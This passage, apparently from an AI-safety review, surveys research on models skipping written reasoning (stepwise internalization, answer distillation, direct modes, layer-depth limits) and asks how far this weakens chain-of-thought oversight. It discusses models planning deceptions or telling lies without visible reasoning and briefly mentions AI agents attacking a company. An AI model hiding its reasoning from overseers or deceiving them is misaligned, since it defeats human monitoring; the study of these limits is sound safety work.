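| Model | Direct training | Hidden-state distillation | Stepwise internalization | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | not tested | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | not tested | 51% | 68% |

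In 2024, Mistral's 51% beat the 44% that GPT-4 scored without written reasoning, but GPT-4 reached 91% with it. The models did worse here than on nine-digit multiplication, even though they had far less written reasoning to internalize, at about 20 tokens per problem.

These figures also show no sign that bigger models internalize better. Stepwise internalization closed 61% of the gap between direct training and written working in GPT-2 Small and 67% in GPT-2 Medium, but only 43% in Mistral and 7% in Phi-3. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Deng and colleagues limited each run to 24 hours on one chip, which may have held back the larger models.

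### Where the steps go

One guess is that the steps move from the text into the layers, with the first step low in the network and each later step higher. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) tested this on the Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained on GSM8K. The problems were chains of small sums, such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and the model had to give the value of A immediately. Yu trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular value from the hidden state at a particular layer. If a probe can correctly predict from layer 20 that D is 3, the model has probably worked out D by that layer.

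In Mistral the values did appear in order, each starting in the layers just after the previous one. But in longer problems the same step appeared in later layers. The second step emerged around layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step ones, and in five-step problems the model reached the last of its 32 layers before computing the final two steps. Its accuracy fell from 78% on three steps to 32% on four and 5% on five. The answers were whole numbers from 0 to 19, so guessing would also score about 5%. In theory, too, the number of layers limits how long such chains can be, but this model had trained on word problems, not chains of equations, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of the decline.

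Yu also gave the problems to Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model not specially trained to skip steps, and told it to answer directly. It got 65% of the five-step problems right, but the probes found little besides the first value and the final answer. Yu concluded that the model was probably relying on experience rather than step-by-step calculation.

That conclusion seems too strong. The numbers were random, so past experience could have helped little, and Yu probed only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. A model reading "D = E − 5" can work out D at that point, store it in the hidden states there, and retrieve it later. A probe at the last token could miss this. When Yu reversed the order of the equations, so that the value of E came last and nothing could be worked out early, Qwen's accuracy on five steps dropped from 65% to 15%. The drop fits early calculation at least as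 well as guessing. Anthropic's experiment with Dallas and Texas had also shown an ordinary model using an unwritten intermediate step, though only one.

Reversing the equations lowered the specially trained Mistral's accuracy even more, from 78% to 14% on three-step problems, and dividing every number by ten lowered it to 10%. With written reasoning, even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved nearly all the problems in any format.

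Multiplication does not follow the one-step-after-another pattern. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used stepwise internalization to train a two-layer network on four-digit multiplication, then analyzed how it worked. It got every test problem right. An identical network trained directly got fewer than 1% right, and so did a larger one with 12 layers.

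To see what the networks have to learn, take 37 × 24 again, one digit of the answer at a time:

- Units: 7 × 4 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2.
- Tens: 7 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 26, plus the carried 2 makes 28, so write 8 and carry 2.
- Hundreds: 3 × 2 = 6, plus the carried 2 makes 8.

Each digit of the answer depends on several pairs of digits from the question and on everything carried from the lower digits. With four-digit numbers, the middle digits of the answer depend on the most pairs. The directly trained network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest, but never learned the four in between. It had reached a solution that no small change to its weights would improve.

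In the network that had trained on written steps, the first of the two layers multiplies pairs of digits and stores each product in the hidden states at some token position. The second layer retrieves the products needed for the next digit of the answer. Two layers can replace dozens of written tokens because most of those tokens recorded products that don't depend on one another and can be computed in parallel.

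Bai and colleagues then got 99% accuracy without showing the network any written steps. They also trained it to predict the running total at each digit (28, 28 and 8 in the example above). So it seems that the written steps mainly showed the network which digits belong together, and that another hint could do the same.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and argues that the difficulty comes from presenting numbers as a line of digits. On a two-dimensional grid, each step uses only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. This result may not apply to language models, which have to take their problems as lines of text.

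Parallel shortcuts also appear in tasks that look strictly sequential. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow simple machines that change state with each input. One example is a counter that adds a number at every move and starts again from zero when it reaches a limit. The written version gives the count after each of up to 25 moves, and the internalized version gives only the final count. For a given number of weights, wide networks succeeded more consistently than deep ones, although deep networks should have done best if the steps were simply carried out in order, layer by layer. The counter allows a parallel shortcut because the order of additions doesn't matter, so a network can add up the moves in groups.

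As Tsilivis and colleagues deleted more of the written steps, accuracy got steadily worse on inputs that differed statistically from the training data. Yu's Mistral had failed in much the same way when the format changed. This is mildly reassuring for an overseer worried about a long hidden plan, because a novel plan is by definition unlike the training data, and a network may not be able to do its steps in parallel.

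### Has it got beyond narrow problems?

Published evidence suggests that models can barely be trained to skip the steps they used to write. The later studies of stepwise internalization described here all used networks smaller than Mistral 7B, and they used the method to learn how internalization works, not to build better models. Tsilivis and colleagues report that other researchers have had mixed results with the method on more sophisticated reasoning.

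One obstacle is the amount of training required. Removing a 2,000-token chain of thought eight tokens at a time, with one pass through the data for each removal, would take 250 passes. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest deleting half of the remaining steps at each stage, so a chain of 2,000 would need only about 11 stages.

They proved that this works for parity, a task in which a network sees a row of ones and minus ones and must give the product of a secret subset of them. Gradient-based training cannot learn this from any reasonable amount of data without intermediate steps, but it learns easily when the steps multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. In their experiment, a four-layer network learned to handle a secret subset of 16 numbers in four stages instead of 15. It ended with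 100% accuracy, with each layer doing one level of the calculation.

However, Huang and colleagues simplified the network and used their knowledge of the solution's structure to fix which positions each layer could update. Nobody has that knowledge for an open-ended problem. Deng and colleagues' training broke down when they merely doubled the rate of deletion, so halving the chain at every stage may well fail on less orderly tasks. Tsilivis and colleagues found some evidence that a schedule may be unnecessary, because training on a mixture of long and short chains could be enough in their experiments.

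The best test on recent models is *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026), which applies a related method. It used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which can either reason at length before answering or go straight to a solution. Training starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the question and some or all of a long chain of thought, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training pushes its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The student thus learns to continue as if it had already done the reasoning that only the teacher received.

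On GSM8K, training the 4-billion-weight model to do without the whole chain of thought cut its output from about 2,300 tokens per problem to roughly 290, while its score fell from 94% to 92%. But before the training, the same model had already scored 86% with 260 tokens in its direct mode, where it still writes out a short solution. Compared with that mode, the training added six percentage points and left the visible solution about as long. Most of the saving came from dropping the long preamble, and the result gives little evidence about whether the model could solve the problems without writing any working.

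Graph colouring is a harder test. The model gets a list of points and connections and must colour each point so that no two connected points have the same colour. This usually takes some trial and error, and the final answer contains none of the working.

| Version of the 4-billion-weight model | Graphs like those in training | Harder graphs | GSM8K | Tokens per familiar graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
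| Written reasoning, before training | 92% | 45% | 94% | about 6,000 |
| Trained to skip the first 70% of its reasoning | 98% | 80% | 88% | about 3,300 |
| Trained to skip all of its reasoning | 12% | 11% | 87% | about 70 |
| Fine-tuned on finished solutions only | 89% | 11% | 0% | about 70 |

Skipping part of the reasoning worked very well, though the comparison is a little unfair because the original model had no special practice on graphs. Skipping all of it failed. This shows that the model couldn't easily do without at least some of the text, even though Kalwar and colleagues start from research suggesting that the correctness of a chain of thought has no causal connection with the correctness of the answer. The partly internalized chains read as if they began in the middle of an argument, so an overseer would see only the later part of the reasoning.

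The fine-tuned version in the last row was trained only on questions and correct solutions, with no reasoning steps. It learned to colour 89% of familiar graphs in about 70 tokens instead of about 6,000, so training can remove almost all of a long written search. But the skill it learned was extremely narrow. On harder graphs the model did far worse than it had with written reasoning, and on GSM8K it could no longer answer at all and produced text until it hit the length limit.

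*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports on a related technique in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The technique uses filler tokens, which are meaningless but give the model extra positions in which to compute before it answers. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly favour particular fillers, but the benefit did not last in the researchers' tests, and fine-tuning failed to pass it on.

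Kalwar and colleagues also tested whether a model that has learned to skip steps in one subject will skip them in another. After training on graph colouring, their larger model wrote less on GSM8K too, but little of the skipping carried over from GSM8K's easier problems to graph colouring. The best version trained on GSM8K still wrote about 4,600 tokens per graph, compared with 5,700 before training, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 87%.

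## What survives when reasoning is distilled into direct answers?

Stepwise internalization needs written steps during training, because it works by removing them a few at a time. A simpler approach is to let a model reason at length, discard the reasoning and train on the answers alone. In 2024, researchers at Meta tried this on a model with 70 billion weights. After training, the model wrote only four tokens to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and it agreed with people more often than when it had written two thousand. The same training brought no improvement on grade-school mathematics.

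### Copying the reasoning, or only its result

Researchers use "distillation" both for training a model on answers alone and for training it on written reasoning, known as traces, which has nearly the opposite effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, it also trained smaller models on R1's traces, and they learned to write long chains of thought themselves. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, use terms from psychology to distinguish the two practices. Copying traces preserves slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"), while copying answers turns it into fast, automatic responses ("System 1").

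Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* how much a student model can gain from traces. They trained copies of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 80,000 mathematics examples each, one with R1's traces and another with ordinary short solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on traces got 87% right and wrote about 4,300 tokens per problem, while the copy trained on short solutions got 53% right with about 430. On the harder 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, they scored 33% and 2% respectively.

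The student trained on traces costs less to run than R1 because it is smaller, but it still writes out its reasoning in full, so an overseer can read it. The spread of trace distillation is therefore not evidence that written reasoning is disappearing, since only the distillation of answers could remove it.

### Four slow techniques, made fast

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used one model, Llama-2-70B-chat, as both teacher and student, and needed no answer key. (This is Ping Yu of Meta, not the Yu who probed Mistral's layers.) The method has three steps:

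1. The model answers each practice question several times with a slow technique that writes intermediate text.
2. A filter keeps the majority answer and drops questions that have none. When the task is to compare two replies, the model sees them in both orders, and the filter drops the pair if the verdict changes.
3. The researchers discard the intermediate text and fine-tune the model on the questions and the surviving answers.

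"Distilling System 2 into System 1" tested distillation on four reasoning techniques. In "Rephrase and Respond", the model first rewrites the question in more detail. In "System 2 Attention", it rewrites the question without irrelevant or leading remarks. In "Branch-Solve-Merge", it lists criteria for judging two replies, scores the replies on each criterion separately and averages the scores. The fourth technique was ordinary chain of thought.

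| Technique and task | Direct answer, before | Slow technique | Direct answer, after | Tokens, slow technique | Tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: join the last letters of words | 30% | 45% | 98% | 42 | 26 |
| Rephrasing: track a coin through several flips | 56% | 77% | 76% | 112 | 50 |
| Removing bias: trivia with a misleading opinion attached | 52% | 76% | 81% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging by criteria: agreement with people (OASST2) | 32% | 49% | 58% | 2,118 | 4 |
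| Judging by criteria: agreement with people (MT-bench) | 28% | 65% | 72% | 2,063 | 4 |
| Chain of thought: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 8% | 53% | 7% | 270 | 18 |

Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. On the last-letter task, the student scored more than twice as high as its teacher, so it can't simply have absorbed the teacher's reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 70%. Much of the gain therefore came from practising an easy task with mostly clean answers. On the coin task, guessing scores about 50%, and adding the hint "Flip means reverse" to the question raised the untrained model's score from 56% to 67%. The trained model also wrote 50 tokens to answer a yes-or-no question, so it could have done some of its reasoning in the answer itself.

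The judging result is much clearer, because four tokens leave no room for written reasoning. On MT-bench, whose conversations were not the source of the training data, the distilled model agreed with people more often than GPT-4 answering directly (68%) and almost as often as GPT-4 with written reasoning (74%). When the two replies swapped places, the model changed its verdict on 81% of pairs before training and 9% afterwards.

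On GSM8K, the distilled model did no better than the original had done after seeing eight sample questions with answers but no reasoning. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts didn't help either. This is the study's most quoted result, but it's weaker evidence than it seems because the training set had only 7,461 pairs, and 43% of the answers in it were wrong. Deng and colleagues had reached 38% on the same test with Mistral 7B, a model a tenth of the size, by training it on answers alone for far more problems. A better training recipe might therefore recover part of the loss on mathematics.

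Yu and colleagues do not settle why some techniques distilled and others did not. One explanation that fits every row of the table is that the tasks that distilled well don't need their steps done in order. A network can find the last letter of each word separately, score two replies on several criteria at once, and count coin flips in any order. Ignoring a misleading remark takes no sequence of steps. In a word problem, by contrast, the second calculation usually needs the result of the first.

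### Weighing options and computing results

In a newer study, *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on much stronger models. They set out to reproduce Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options in a single forward pass without writing any text. Jev's training method is secret, so they built their own version from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that can reason in text.

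Yu and colleagues had kept only the final answer. Duan and colleagues kept the model's confidence in every option. For each practice question, the model reasons twice, and they record the probabilities it gives the options at the end of each chain of thought. Suppose there are three options, and the two chains end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, becomes the target. The same model then sees the question without any reasoning, and training adjusts its first answer token towards that target by minimising

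H(q, p) + κ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

q is the target, and p is the probabilities the model currently gives without reasoning. H, the cross-entropy, is smallest when p matches q. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from p₀, its direct answers before training, and κ is a small number (usually 0.05) that keeps the model from losing other skills. There is one more term for rating questions.

On a benchmark of 10,938 decisions, Qwen3.8-27B got 73.8% right when it answered without reasoning and 79.5% when it reasoned at length. After training on about 39,000 questions, it got 79.2% without reasoning and typically answered in about a tenth of a second. Judged by average accuracy alone, the trained model's direct answers kept almost all of the benefit of reasoning.

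The average covers large differences between tasks. Distillation recovered most of the improvement from reasoning on tasks such as recognising what a customer wants, labelling emotions or spotting harmful requests. It recovered a quarter or less of the improvement on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests of difficult academic questions. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to weigh the evidence for each option in a single pass, but not to do a calculation with intermediate results, even when it trains on the outcome of that calculation.

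Jev showed a similar split on quotients that fell close to a rounding boundary. It gave the correct whole number 44% of the time but came within one of it 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B got 53% exactly right without reasoning and 98% with it. Both models could estimate the size of the result in a single pass, but getting the last digit right usually took written working.

### Models with a direct mode

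Many developers now sell one model with both a reasoning mode and a direct mode. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models. The first two build up reasoning, and the next two add the ability to answer without it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the developers merge the modes by fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. To switch reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section before the model's reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it.

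*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes, one without reasoning and two with different amounts of it. DeepSeek first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning, with a different length penalty for each mode, and then combined more than ten of them into one model. In this last stage the student writes its own text, the specialists supply their probabilities for each next token, and training minimises

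Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the student's probabilities, πᵢ those of specialist i, and wᵢ the weight given to that specialist. DeepSeek describes the direct mode as suited to quick responses based on habits or simple rules, and recommends the reasoning modes for planning and complex problems. The model also makes some small decisions with a single special token, such as whether a question needs a web search.

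A direct mode sounds like a model that reasons silently. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and found that it mostly isn't one.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (no reasoning mode) | Qwen3-8B, direct mode | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60%, 703 tokens | 83%, 958 tokens | 93%, 4,384 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 7%, 1,729 tokens | 24%, 4,062 tokens | 63%, 11,395 tokens |
| GPQA | 30%, 775 tokens | 48%, 1,365 tokens | 59%, 7,451 tokens |

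In direct mode, the reasoning section was empty and the model wrote its reasoning in the reply instead, sometimes with phrases like "Wait — this is not correct". A second model judged replies from three Qwen3 models and found such reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies.

Wang and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-weight model on a mixture of R1's traces and short solutions, to see what a direct mode gains from sharing its weights with a reasoning mode. In direct mode it got 77% on MATH500, against 53% for the copy trained only on short solutions, but it wrote about 2,970 tokens per problem instead of 430. On the AIME problems, its direct replies were only about 850 tokens long, and it scored just 5%. So the direct mode had learned to reason from the traces, but on MATH500 it did so mostly in writing. With a better training recipe, Wang and colleagues cut the direct replies of such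 a model from 1,085 tokens to 585 without losing accuracy, which suggests that much of the extra text was unnecessary.

This makes progress in direct modes hard to interpret. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists a 2025 AIME score of 19% for the direct mode of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and 47% for a later version that Alibaba labelled 2507. The newer model may do more in each forward pass or write more working in its replies, and we can't tell which from the score. For the same reason, *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) avoids using Qwen3's direct mode as a student in distillation experiments, since an apparent gain might come from the model silently reactivating reasoning it learned earlier.

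On routine tasks there may be little reasoning to preserve. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compares reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly at detecting sentiment. Reasoning lowered the average score by 4.8 points on film reviews and 3.6 on product reviews, and raised it by 2 on a test with many different emotions. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which models learned to assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Training on short answers to this one task unintentionally stopped the models from reasoning in text, even with the reasoning mode switched on. Nearly all of them were more accurate than the original models in either mode.

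### Does the skill carry over to new tasks?

Distilled skills that work only on practised tasks would be little help in forming a new plan to deceive overseers.

Distilled skills carry over to new examples of the same kind. Yu and colleagues' judge did well on MT-bench, and Duan and colleagues' model beat its untrained version by about seven percentage points on freshly written questions. But a new example of a familiar decision is a much easier test than a new procedure. Kalwar and colleagues' model, fine-tuned to colour graphs without any working, could no longer answer word problems at all.

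Another weakness appears in long tasks, where small differences in reliability can compound. Duan and colleagues took a customer-service agent and let Jev choose each action, while the original language model still wrote the messages and details. The typical episode's duration fell from 267 seconds to 161, but the success rate dropped from 78% to 66%. If an episode needs 13 correct decisions in a row, an agent that gets each one right 98% of the time succeeds in 77% of episodes, and one that gets 97% right succeeds in 67%. This calculation simplifies real episodes, because an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake, and some of the failures came from the language model's part of the work.

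*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested direct decisions in 138 simulated environments, including shopping sites, coding tasks and games. Jev and two other models tied at 67.8% on isolated steps taken from agents' work. On complete tasks, the four small models built for single decisions succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose language model, scored highest at 32.9%.

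Gemma wasn't reasoning in text either, so this result isn't evidence in favor of written reasoning. At each step, Chen and colleagues read its choice from a single forward pass. It completed about a third of the tasks without writing a plan, though the software helped by listing the possible actions and keeping a record of what had happened so far. This matters for oversight because a model might pursue a long course of action one choice at a time, leaving a record of its actions but not of its reasons.

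None of these studies tested deception, but their results suggest which parts of it models could first learn to do without written reasoning. Guessing what a person will believe, or whether anyone is likely to check a log, requires weighing evidence, and that kind of judgment distils well. So a distilled model could probably tell a convenient lie without writing out its reasoning. Planning a scheme in which each move depends on the result of the last is closer to the multi-step problems on which distillation recovered little.

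### What Go players' networks learned from search

Board games offer a rare case where researchers measured the same system with and without its slow reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), combined a neural network with a search. The network took a position and immediately produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The search used these to explore possible continuations, 1,600 per move during training, and produced better probabilities. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's probabilities and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better training targets for the network, and this cycle repeated over millions of games.

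This is answer distillation repeated many times, under excellent conditions. The rules never change, the computer can play out any line exactly, and every game ends with a clear result. DeepMind published the strength of the final system on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten games for each one lost:

| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, no search | 3,055 |
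| AlphaGo Fan, with search (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, with search (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, the network played almost as well as the system that had used search to beat a professional two years earlier. It did so in positions it had never seen, since almost every game of Go soon becomes unique. But even after the network had trained extensively on the results of search, adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 points, a gap at which the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000.

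For an overseer, how capable a model is without written reasoning may matter more than how much written reasoning adds. A language model could keep gaining a great deal from written reasoning while its direct answers became as good as those an earlier generation reached by reasoning in text. If the earlier generation could plan a deception in writing, the newer one might be able to plan one without writing it down.

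The analogy is limited because AlphaGo Zero's network transferred its skill to new positions in one game, and the experiment didn't require it to learn another. Language models that choose in a single pass are far weaker in the games researchers have tried. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), three decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B got between 22% and 33% of the way through the games in the BALROG benchmark. No other model got beyond 9.7% with reasoning switched off.

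### Why companies guard the text

Traces are valuable to competitors because a small model that copies them learns far more mathematics than one that copies short solutions, as Wang and colleagues' experiment shows. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying frontier models in this way, including their reasoning steps. A provider can protect itself by hiding the traces from customers.

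Hiding the reasoning trace is an incomplete defence against distillation. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a way to train a student without access to the teacher's hidden reasoning, by prompting the teacher for a brief solution, prompting it to expand on that solution, and training the student on the visible text. Hiding the trace also does nothing to protect skills that a student can learn from answers alone, such as judging chatbot replies, for which a rival needs only the teacher's verdicts.

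Hidden traces are still text, so the provider can monitor them and show them to outside investigators, though customers and independent researchers without special access can no longer check them. Kahn quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

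Reasoning in hidden states would be even harder to copy, because there would be no trace to leak. Kahn notes that obscuring part of a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, which gives developers a commercial reason to do it beyond any saving in computation. But written traces are also useful to the company that owns them. Alibaba used its large Qwen3 models to train the small ones at much lower cost, and R1's traces worked for training models that DeepSeek had not designed. A developer whose best model reasoned only in hidden states could train its smaller models on that model's answers, but not on written reasoning. Which motive is stronger probably depends on whether a company worries more about rivals or about the cost of its own range of models.

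### Distilling into something people can read

A slow model can leave behind programs as well as answers and weights. Zheng and colleagues had language models write short programs for 27 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, setting down a lander and playing Pong. The model has a limited number of attempts to test a program, study the results and revise the code. After that, the program runs without the language model.

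In the standard set-up, Claude Opus 5 wrote the best programs, which scored 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. The crude programs that the models started from averaged 0.204. Another model, GLM-5.3, reached 0.746 when the researchers ran the process five times and kept the best program for each task. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 0.656, though with only one training run per task. The better of two small decision models similar to Jev reached 0.239 with no practice on the tasks. Claude Opus 5 took 23 hours in total to write its programs. Testing them all then took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the better decision model needed about 74 hours on a graphics card.

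These programs answer as directly as a distilled network does, but a person can read the rules in the code, test them on awkward cases and be sure they won't change between runs. The code doesn't show why the model chose those rules, and a harmful rule could go unnoticed in a long program. Each program also handles only one task with well-defined inputs, so this approach doesn't work for most of what people ask language models to do.

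Written instructions can also replace some reasoning on loosely defined tasks. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), a coding agent studied GPT-5.4-mini's attempts at household and customer-service tasks, many of which failed, and wrote rules for its prompt based on them. On a simulated household and a retail help desk, the model did better with these rules and no reasoning than with reasoning and no rules. The runs with reasoning used roughly three to four and a half times as many tokens per episode. In much of that reasoning, the model was working out the same advice each time, such as which check to run next and when not to give up. Putting this advice in the prompt saves tokens, and an overseer can read it once, before the model starts work.

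## How much reasoning fits between one written token and the next?

The number of layers in a model limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it writes the next token. Researchers can calculate this limit from the model's design, and for a large transformer it is several thousand elementary operations in sequence. A model may complete fewer steps than the limit allows. Researchers disagree about whether the limit is low enough to stop a model from planning a deception without writing any of the plan down.

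### How a few layers can do many steps

Suppose a text lists who reports to whom in a large company, and the question is who is eight levels above Ann. In each layer, every token position can fetch information that the previous layer stored at other positions. The obvious method is to find Ann's boss in one layer, that person's boss in the next, and so on for eight layers. If the network runs out of layers, it has to write the name it has reached and continue in the next pass.

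A faster method works on the whole list at once. In the first layer, each person's position records that person's boss. In the second, each position reads what the boss's position recorded, which identifies the person two levels up. Each further layer doubles the distance, so the third reaches four levels up and the fourth reaches eight. If one lookup takes one layer, 11 layers are enough for a chain of 1,024 people.

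This works because the network can compute everybody's answer in parallel, before determining which ones it will need. Chess has far too many possible positions for that. So the number of layers strictly limits the number of dependent steps only when there is no parallel shortcut.

### What fixed-depth transformers can compute

Theorists study these limits by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the comparison is suitable because both work in parallel, in a fixed number of stages. One type of gate in these circuits outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

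A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of rearrangements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, under a standard conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length without written steps. With written steps it is easy, because the model can write down the new order after each rearrangement.

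The paper also proves, more generally, that a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. For each gate, it reads the gate's inputs from the text, computes the output and writes it down. The next pass reads that output as an ordinary token, so the count of dependent layers starts again from zero.

How much a model gains from chain of thought depends on how much it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) works out several cases, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) tightens the result for very short chains, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) gives the result for long ones.

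| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any task that needs only a fixed number of possible states to keep track of, such as the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

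For an input of 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17. In theory, therefore, a few written words add little, but a chain of thought about as long as the input adds a lot.

Extra layers are more powerful than a few extra words. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Increasing the number of written steps at the same rate instead probably wouldn't be enough. Making the layers wider hardly helps either, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length.

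Several of these theorems depend on unproved conjectures, and the theorems concern networks that must handle inputs of every length, whereas a real model only receives inputs up to some maximum length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* adds that no training can make a transformer of fixed depth solve a problem that is beyond it, but a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them.

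### Counting the operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a number for a particular model by breaking its calculation into elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one level. Adding eight numbers takes three levels, because the network can add four pairs, then two pairs, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up.

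Opaque serial depth is the number of levels on the longest path that passes through no readable text. Every written token restarts the count, so a transformer that reasons in text for an hour has the same opaque serial depth as one that writes a single word after an equally long text.

Many circuits can produce the same outputs, so the full definition uses the depth of the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size condition, a gigantic lookup table could replace any network and make it look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper bounds. They calculated these for Google's open Gemma 3 models in terms of T, the number of tokens in the context.

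| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context adds 8 to 20 levels, a negligible increase.

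Brown-Cohen and colleagues also looked at mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few. The experts work side by side, so adding more of them makes a model larger without making it deeper. Their software gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model, which has 91 billion weights and uses about 11 billion per token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The Gemma figure is higher than the one calculated by hand because the software misses some simplifications. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones.

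The comparison is uneven, however, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens. The short context makes little difference, since cutting Gemma 3 12B's context from 131,072 tokens to 512 would remove only 128 levels. The number of layers matters much more, and a developer could give a mixture-of-experts model more of them.

### A formula and a worked example

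Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, give an approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers make up the hidden state at each token), S is the context length, and the brackets mean rounding up. In each layer, the hidden states go through four large multiplications in a row. Each multiplication adds up thousands of products, which takes roughly log₂ d levels. Attention, the part of the layer that fetches information from other tokens, adds up contributions from the whole context, which takes log₂ S levels. The remaining 17 levels cover smaller operations.

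In a model with 64 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer has 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 levels, so the whole network has 64 × 86 = 5,504.

For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives a depth of 1,976, and a detailed calculation by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had calculated 4,490 for the same network. Most of the gap comes from what each group counts as one operation, and from Sheffield and colleagues' extra effort to find steps that can run in parallel. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

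The formula also gives the effect of various changes to the 64-layer model.

| Change | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,504 |
| Double the context length | 5,568 |
| Double the hidden size | 5,760 |
| Double the number of layers | 11,008 |
| Loop the whole network twice for each token | 11,008 |
| Write 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 5,504 |
| Train the model to skip steps it used to write | 5,504 |
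| Reason in 1,000 latent steps without text | 5,504,000 |

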